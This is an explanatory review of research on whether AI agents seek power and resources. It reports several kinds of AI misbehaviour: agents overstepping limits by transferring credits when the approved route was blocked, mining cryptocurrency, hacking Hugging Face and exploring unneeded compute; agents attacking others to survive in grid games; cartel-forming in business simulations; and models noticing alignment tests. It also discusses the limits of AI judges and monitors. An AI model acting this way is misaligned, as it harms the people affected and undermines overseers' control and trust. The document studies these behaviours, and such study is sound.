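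The models also showed little sign of seeking more than the task needed. In one run with the approved route blocked, the team was 500 credits short, and the model GLM-5.1 transferred exactly 500. GPT-5.5 faced the same shortage, reported it and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues reviewed the logs and confirmed 83 of the 86 cases as shortcuts taken to complete the task. In 74 of those, the model had tried the approved route first.

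Azarm, Wei and Nambiar (2026), in *SysAdmin*, put seven models in charge of a Linux computer for 2,800 maintenance tasks in total. An AI judge looked for actions beyond what each task required, such as diverting processor time or collecting unnecessary data. It flagged 51 tasks, and human reviewers confirmed 40 of them. The corrected rate of power-seeking ranged from 0 to 5.6% depending on the model, and the average score for acquiring resources was 0.87% before correction. The judge can recognise blatant cases, since it flagged all 40 runs in which the prompt explicitly told a model to gain privileges and expand its role. Subtle cases may have been missed, because the reviewers checked only a sample of the tasks the judge had cleared and assumed that the rest were harmless too.

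Threatening to terminate the models for poor results did not make them seek power more often. The uncorrected rate of power-seeking was 1% with the threat and 2% without it. Task difficulty mattered more. Models sought power in 8.7% of tasks that took 16 to 20 turns, compared with 1% of tasks that took five or fewer. Grok 4 Fast, which usually gave up on hard tasks after four or five turns, had a rate of zero. Persistence explains this pattern better than an appetite for resources does, and Yudkowsky expects training on hard problems to select for persistence. Some of the power-seeking may have been confusion. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate partly because it saw a list of upcoming tasks and started on them without being asked.

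### Simulated competition for energy

Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, placed AI agents on a grid where they lost energy every turn and died when it ran out. The researchers didn't tell the agents to survive, but did tell them that they could kill a neighbour and take its energy. In the harshest test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each, and the world contained no other energy.

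GPT-4o attacked in 83% of trials and two Gemini models in 50%. GPT-4.1 and both Claude models never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, so there were probably only six trials per model. The agents were close to death, so their attacks count as self-preservation rather than power-seeking under the definition in *Human Values Matter*.

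Adding one sentence telling the agent it was a player in a simulation game cut GPT-4o's attack rate from 83% to 17%. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked half the time with or without the sentence. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that GPT-4o's original attacks reflected genuine survival instincts. A simpler reading is that GPT-4o was continuing a story about starvation, since the added sentence didn't change the rules or the energy.

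In another test, the agents had to fetch a treasure. GPT-4o always headed for it when the path was safe, but only a third of the time when the path crossed a deadly poison zone. This caution was not instrumental to the task, because staying alive did not help it get the treasure. Masumori and Ikegami think models absorb such habits from human writing, which is full of people trying to survive. That seems plausible, though GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also learned from human writing and went through the poison every time.

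Other experiments have several agents draw on a shared pool that regrows. In the version that *Theory of Scene* (2026) uses, the pool holds up to 100 units. After each of 12 rounds, the remaining units double, but the pool collapses if it falls below five. The prompt tells each agent to maximise its own long-run harvest, so the goal of acquiring more comes from the experimenters. Even with this goal, agents do better by holding back. If together they take 50 units in each of the first 11 rounds and everything in the last, they get 650 units, compared with 100 if they take everything at once. Agents that empty the pool have therefore failed at their assigned task, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) accordingly treats overuse as a coordination failure.

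Business simulations also give the model the goal of making money. According to NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price-fixing in AI safety tests*, the testing company Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for the older Claude Opus 4.8. Two identical models would differ by this much in about one in ten such comparisons. The result is better evidence of which methods a model will use to make money than of whether it wants money for its own projects.

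### Whether training rewards it

Training could teach a model to seek resources even when no prompt asks it to. In *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026) tested one small model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 successive points in its training. They used InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 written scenarios that Yufei He and colleagues introduced in 2025. An AI judge checked each answer for signs of instrumental goals.

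| Stage of training | Answers with signs of instrumental goals |
|---|---|
| After learning from example answers | 25.0% |
| After learning which answers people prefer | 38.2% |
| Step 200 of reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 46.1% |
| Final model | 11.8% |

The rate had already risen before reinforcement learning began, and it ended up lower than at the start, even though one might most expect power-seeking to appear at this stage because it rewards success directly. A larger model from the same family also finished lower, at 22.4% compared with 35.5%. The exact rates are uncertain, since a second AI judge agreed with the first on only 55% of answers at step 200. The test covers what a model writes rather than what it does, and its six categories are mostly about deception and avoiding shutdown, so its results bear on resources only indirectly.

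For its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), Anthropic checked whether its own training rewarded such behaviour. It asked an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to examine each of the model's training environments and score from 0 to 100 how far it might encourage power-seeking, acquiring resources or other broad ambitions. The evaluation kept failing on 0.3% of the environments, which staff checked by hand. None of the others scored above 18. This makes it less likely that Anthropic rewards the behaviour by accident. However, the auditor was a version of the model being examined, and a model could also generalise from harmless tasks in ways that can't be seen in any single environment.

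### Incidents outside planned tests

*Let It Flow* (2025), an Alibaba paper on training a coding agent called ROME, reports a case of resource-seeking by an AI agent. A firewall flagged traffic from the training servers. According to the logs, an agent had used the servers' processors to mine cryptocurrency and had opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer. It had not been prompted to do either, and its tasks did not require them. The paper calls these events "instrumental side effects" of reinforcement learning.

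Some readers took this as the first real case of an AI acquiring money to help with its task. Others pointed out, in the discussion under *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue*, that the paper doesn't include any explanation of what the money was for. One of them quotes a reply attributed to Alibaba, according to which the model was investigating unusual processor use for a security audit and simulated a miner to create something suspicious to find. If so, the model wasn't trying to acquire money. But according to the same reply, everything happened inside an isolated sandbox, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's account of an outside connection. Until someone publishes the logs, the case is weak evidence for either view.

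During an internal evaluation in 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI found agents behaved worst when they had a task that might be impossible and a lot of time and computing power to spend on it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, told Scientific American that the agent was rogue in the sense that "just solve this task" had turned into something clearly unintended, which he distinguished from a model developing malicious goals of its own.

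A smaller incident is closer to premise 3. Webull's *OpenAI Warns Autonomous AI Agents Could Learn To Bypass Safeguards* reports that when OpenAI tested new safeguards on a model that had misbehaved, the remaining failures included the model "exploring other compute resources without a clear reason". OpenAI rated these failures as low in severity. The model might have had a general tendency to seek computing power, or it might have been exploring aimlessly.

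Collections of incidents can't show how common such behaviour is. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by METR, which tests AI systems, includes only the most interesting cheating cases from METR's own evaluations, along with cases that companies chose to disclose.

### Telling the explanations apart

An agent that takes something it wasn't given may be pursuing an instrumental goal, imitating people described in human writing, or persisting too long with a task. The scenario or scoring may also have created a false impression.

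| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Instrumental goal | Agents with many different goals take useful resources, including spare ones, and ignore useless ones | Usefulness matters, but GLM-5.1 took only the credits it needed |
| Imitation | A new story changes the behaviour when the payoffs stay the same | One sentence cut GPT-4o's attacks from 83% to 17% |
| Over-persistence | The behaviour follows failed attempts and stops once the agent can finish or report failure | Two Gemini models took shortcuts in 13 of 18 blocked runs, but in 4 of 18 when they had an accepted way to report the problem |
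| Artefact | The behaviour disappears when the rules are clear or people check the scoring | Vague rules raised shortcuts from 4 to 14, and reviewers rejected 11 of the 51 cases in *SysAdmin* |

These explanations overlap, since an agent that takes credits because it won't give up on a task is using them instrumentally. But that agent has no reason to take more once the task is done. Researchers could distinguish the explanations by giving agents a wide range of goals, letting them finish an easy first task, and leaving spare computing credits within reach that would help with later tasks. A merely persistent agent would leave the credits alone. An agent with the kind of instrumental goal that Omohundro and Bostrom describe would take them whether the scenario was about a struggling company or an abstract puzzle. If agents took them only in dramatic scenarios, imitation would be the better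 explanation.

### Agents that could win outright

None of these systems had a real chance to seize power. The most an agent could gain was some credits, access or simulated energy, and its developers could switch it off afterwards. An agent that would seize power only if it was almost certain to succeed would behave the same in these tests as one that never would. Tarsney expects the usefulness of power to predict behaviour best when near-absolute power is within reach, so these tests cover the situations where his theory is least predictive. In Thorstad's terms, the tests provide evidence about what agents pursue, but hardly any about whether an agent would go as far as disempowering humanity.

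*Institutional AI* (2026) cites a review that found no clear example of full, intentional power-seeking, and attributes this to the limited abilities of current systems rather than a flaw in the theory. That may be right, but if current systems are too weak for their good behaviour to be evidence against the theory, their occasional bad behaviour is also only weak evidence for it.

Simulations can vary how much power an agent has. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four AI agents share a renewable pool of money for 12 rounds. Agents with equal power kept the pool nearly full, while pools shared by unequal agents collapsed earlier and more often. However, there were only five runs of each kind, and a model cast as a king may be imitating the kings in stories. A better experiment would use neutral wording and vary the chance that an attempt to seize everything would succeed, raising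 it in small steps from 10% to 99%. If agents made steadily more attempts as their odds improved, that would be a warning about agents with even better odds.

A capable model might realise that such an offer was a test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra lists this kind of awareness among the limitations of its alignment evaluations. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found clear signs of it in only 11 of their 1,680 transcripts, but they could count only those in which the model stated its suspicion. One Gemini model wrote that if it violated policy, "I'd fail an alignment test".

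Low rates are also less reassuring when an act can't be undone. The two models that never took a shortcut had 168 runs each, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.8%. At that rate, a model doing a million similar tasks a day would take about 18,000 shortcuts a day. Nobody knows how moving credits between teams relates to being willing to seize power stations, so these figures can't be converted into a probability of takeover.

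Anthropic has become slightly more cautious in assessing the risk from its models. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, the company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low rather than very low", because recently disclosed incidents had made it less certain. In a risk update earlier that year, it said Mythos Preview appeared better aligned than any previous model but was also more dangerous, since a more capable system can do more harm with the same tendencies.
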